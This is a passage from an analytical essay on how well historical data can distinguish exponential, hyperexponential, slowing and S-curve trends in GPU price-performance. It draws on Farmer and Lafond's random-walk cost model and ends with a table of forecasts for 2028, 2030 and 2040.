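AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* found that CPU benchmark performance per dollar from 2006 to 2020 fitted either an exponential or a straight line on linear axes. The exponential grew 16 per cent a year, about eightfold in all. On a straight line with the same eightfold gain, growth slows from 50 per cent a year to 6 per cent. Extended to 2030, the exponential reaches about 35 times the 2006 level and the straight line 13 times.

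Even a clearly negative c would not show whether growth dropped once or slowed gradually, since either would make it negative. Suppose growth drops abruptly by 0.46 doublings a year halfway through a 15-year record. The best-fitting smooth curve stays within a third of a doubling of the true line. If individual cards typically miss the line by a whole doubling, 57 cards are hardly enough to tell the two apart.

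### Shocks that persist

Real data are less informative than the formula implies, because the errors are not independent. If a new factory process turns out to be expensive, every chip made with it costs more, and the next process starts from that higher cost.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, built this kind of persistence into a model of technology costs and applied it to 53 technologies. Their basic equation is a random walk with drift:

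ln C(t) = ln C(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where C is the cost, μ is the average yearly change in its logarithm and n(t) is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. In a straight-line fit, a bad year is a single point off the line. In a random walk, it shifts the starting point for all later years.

If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly proportional to

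τ + τ²/m.

The τ term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated trend, which carries into every year of the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead from five yearly changes, the error in the trend contributes two-thirds of the total.

Most of the data came from a Santa Fe Institute database. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. The remaining 53 include transistors, memory chips, hard disks, plastics, solar panels and Japanese beer. For a backtest, they estimated the trend at each possible past date from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

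The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond could match the size of the errors only by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. A technology that beats its trend one year therefore tends to beat it the next, which a forecaster could easily mistake for acceleration.

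Farmer and Lafond's results still give some support to using a plain exponential as the default forecast. Forecasts improved with longer histories, at least up to the 16 years they tested in most detail, as one would expect if growth rates seldom change. Some technologies did break from their trends, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. They also accept that computing may have accelerated over longer periods, and consider the exponential a reasonable approximation for about 50 years or less.

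*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested whether production data improves cost forecasts, since manufacturers learn by making things. A rule that ties cost to the total number of units ever made forecast only slightly better than a random walk over time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

Farmer and Lafond's results also help estimate how well GPU data could reveal a change in the growth rate. Across their technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in ln C, so a doubling time of 2.95 years implies a K of 0.20, or 0.29 doublings. If log price-performance follows a random walk, the standard error of the change in its growth rate over L years is K·√(12/L), even if one year's random shock does not carry over into the next. Over 15 years, the 95 per cent interval for that change is ±0.50 doublings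 a year.

The number of cards does not appear in this formula. Cards released in the same year all share that year's shock, so adding more of them provides almost no information. Only more years of data help, and the improvement is slow. On these figures, detecting the bend in Kurzweil's equation would take about 60 years of data, and longer if shocks carry over from one year to the next.

GPU prices probably lie somewhere between the two models. The price rise during the 2017 cryptocurrency boom soon faded, but a new tensor core permanently raises the level from which the next chip starts.

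### Generations and break dates

Cards of one generation often share a chip, which further reduces the effective number of observations. At one generation every two years, a 15-year record contains about seven generations. If all the cards in a generation deviated from the curve by the same amount, the 57 frontier cards would count as only about seven independent points. With σ = 1, the uncertainty in the change of growth rate would then exceed ±1 doubling a year, three times the average rate.

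Steps in price-performance between GPU generations can also make the trend appear to bend when it doesn't, depending on where the record starts and ends, as in the twelve quarters of AI chip purchases.

Many claims of slowing depend on a break date chosen after looking at the plot. If an analyst tests ten independent dates, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. Being free to choose the endpoints creates the same problem, as it did with Wikipedia's table.

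A break in a trend is more convincing when its date could be predicted from its cause or when separate records show it at about the same time. The end of Dennard scaling, around 2005, was a reason to expect a slowdown, but TOP500 performance kept growing at the same pace until 2013. The FP32 prices in Wikipedia's table change direction at about the same time as the TOP500, which is some evidence that the break is real. The two records are not fully separate, though, because both depend on the same chip factories.

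### Finding a ceiling before reaching it

Growth that looks steady could also be the lower part of an S-curve. In a logistic curve, a factor of 1 − P/C reduces the original growth rate as price-performance, P, approaches its ceiling, C. When P is far below C, this factor is so close to 1 that ordinary scatter in the data hides its effect, so early data provide almost no information about C.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even noise-free data can fail to reveal where the ceiling is. In one of its examples, the braking term stays at 1 until P reaches half the ceiling, then starts to fall. Growth up to that point is exactly exponential whatever the ceiling is, so even unlimited perfect measurements from that period could not distinguish a ceiling of twice the current level from one of a thousand times.

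They also simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each day's cases arrived. Until the true midpoint, around day 20, the fits kept placing the midpoint close to the date of the forecast. Because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, estimates of the ceiling tended towards twice the current level. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, logistic fits are often biased towards a low ceiling. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to GPU data is therefore likely to find that growth is about to slow, whatever the year.

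Another of the simulations shows how much outside knowledge helps. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in roughly the first quarter of its climb, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Both averages look accurate partly because the method assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Nobody has such a range for the price-performance of chips.

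At the midpoint of a logistic curve, the doubling time is twice the original one, and only one doubling remains. Excluding the one-time gain from switching to GPUs, the FP32 price-performance of the machines in Wikipedia's table doubled about every 1.9 years before 2012 and every 3.2 years afterwards. If this slowdown had been the approach to a logistic ceiling, price-performance could have risen only about 2.5-fold more, but it rose 15-fold by 2025. The slowdown of the early 2010s was therefore not the approach to the top of a simple logistic curve, although a higher ceiling could still lie ahead.

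### Predictions for 2030

The curves below show price-performance relative to 2025, which is set to 1. The natural measure is how much computing the average dollar spent on AI chips buys, which was 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. All the curves except the first and the fourth start with a doubling time of two years, close to the recent pace for AI chips. The fourth assumes that growth slows to a doubling time of 3.2 years, the figure found for data-centre GPUs when their one-time gains are excluded.

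| Hypothesis | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential, Kurzweil's equation | 11 | 56 | 380,000 |
| Hyperexponential from today's pace, growth rate rising 1.2% a year | 2.9 | 6.0 | 300 |
| Exponential, doubling every 2 years | 2.8 | 5.7 | 180 |
| Step down to a doubling every 3.2 years | 1.9 | 3.0 | 26 |
| Continuous slowing, doubling time lengthening by 0.4 years annually | 2.3 | 3.3 | 11 |
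| S-curve with a ceiling at ten times the 2025 level | 2.6 | 4.3 | 9.7 |

Kurzweil's equation predicts so much more by 2030 because it starts with a doubling time of 0.9 years, not because of how quickly that doubling time shrinks. The second row has the same rate of acceleration but starts at the measured pace, and by 2030 it is only 5 per cent above the plain exponential. Growth could therefore be hyperexponential without producing much more computing per dollar this decade than the plain exponential predicts. Nagy and colleagues had a similar difficulty with much longer records, which showed that growth was accelerating but not which curve it followed.

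New data could rule out or confirm Kurzweil's hypothesis first. With Farmer and Lafond's noise estimates and 18 yearly changes of past data, the 95 per cent range for a three-year forecast from the plain exponential extends a factor of 3.7 either way. Its upper end for 2028 is about 10.5 times the 2025 level, just below the 11 times that Kurzweil's equation requires. If the average dollar in 2028 buys only two or three times as much performance as in 2025, his curve will have been far too high. A gain of more than tenfold, in the same number format and with chip makers' margins unchanged, would be strong evidence for something much faster than the recent trend.

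The other five predictions for 2030 differ by only a factor of two, while the plain exponential's range extends a factor of about six in either direction. Price changes could easily hide differences this small. If NVIDIA's margin on servers fell to 50 per cent, price-performance would rise 1.7-fold, which would lift the step-down prediction from 3.0 to 5.0, close to the plain exponential's 5.7.

NVIDIA's Rubin will be an early but weak test of whether the plain exponential or the step down fits better. If Rubin arrives two years after Blackwell with twice the FP16 speed, it would fit the plain exponential only at a price no higher than Blackwell's. A price about 30 per cent higher would fit the step down. But one generation is only one observation, and a temporary rise in memory prices could also explain the higher price. It would help to track transistor density, speed in a fixed format,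 production cost and margins separately.

Distinguishing a step down from continuous slowing will take longer. The two predictions are almost the same in 2030, even though the doubling time is still 3.2 years after a step down and has reached 4 years under continuous slowing. The predicted levels don't differ by more than a factor of two until 2040, and even that difference is smaller than the error Farmer and Lafond's method would give for a forecast so far ahead.
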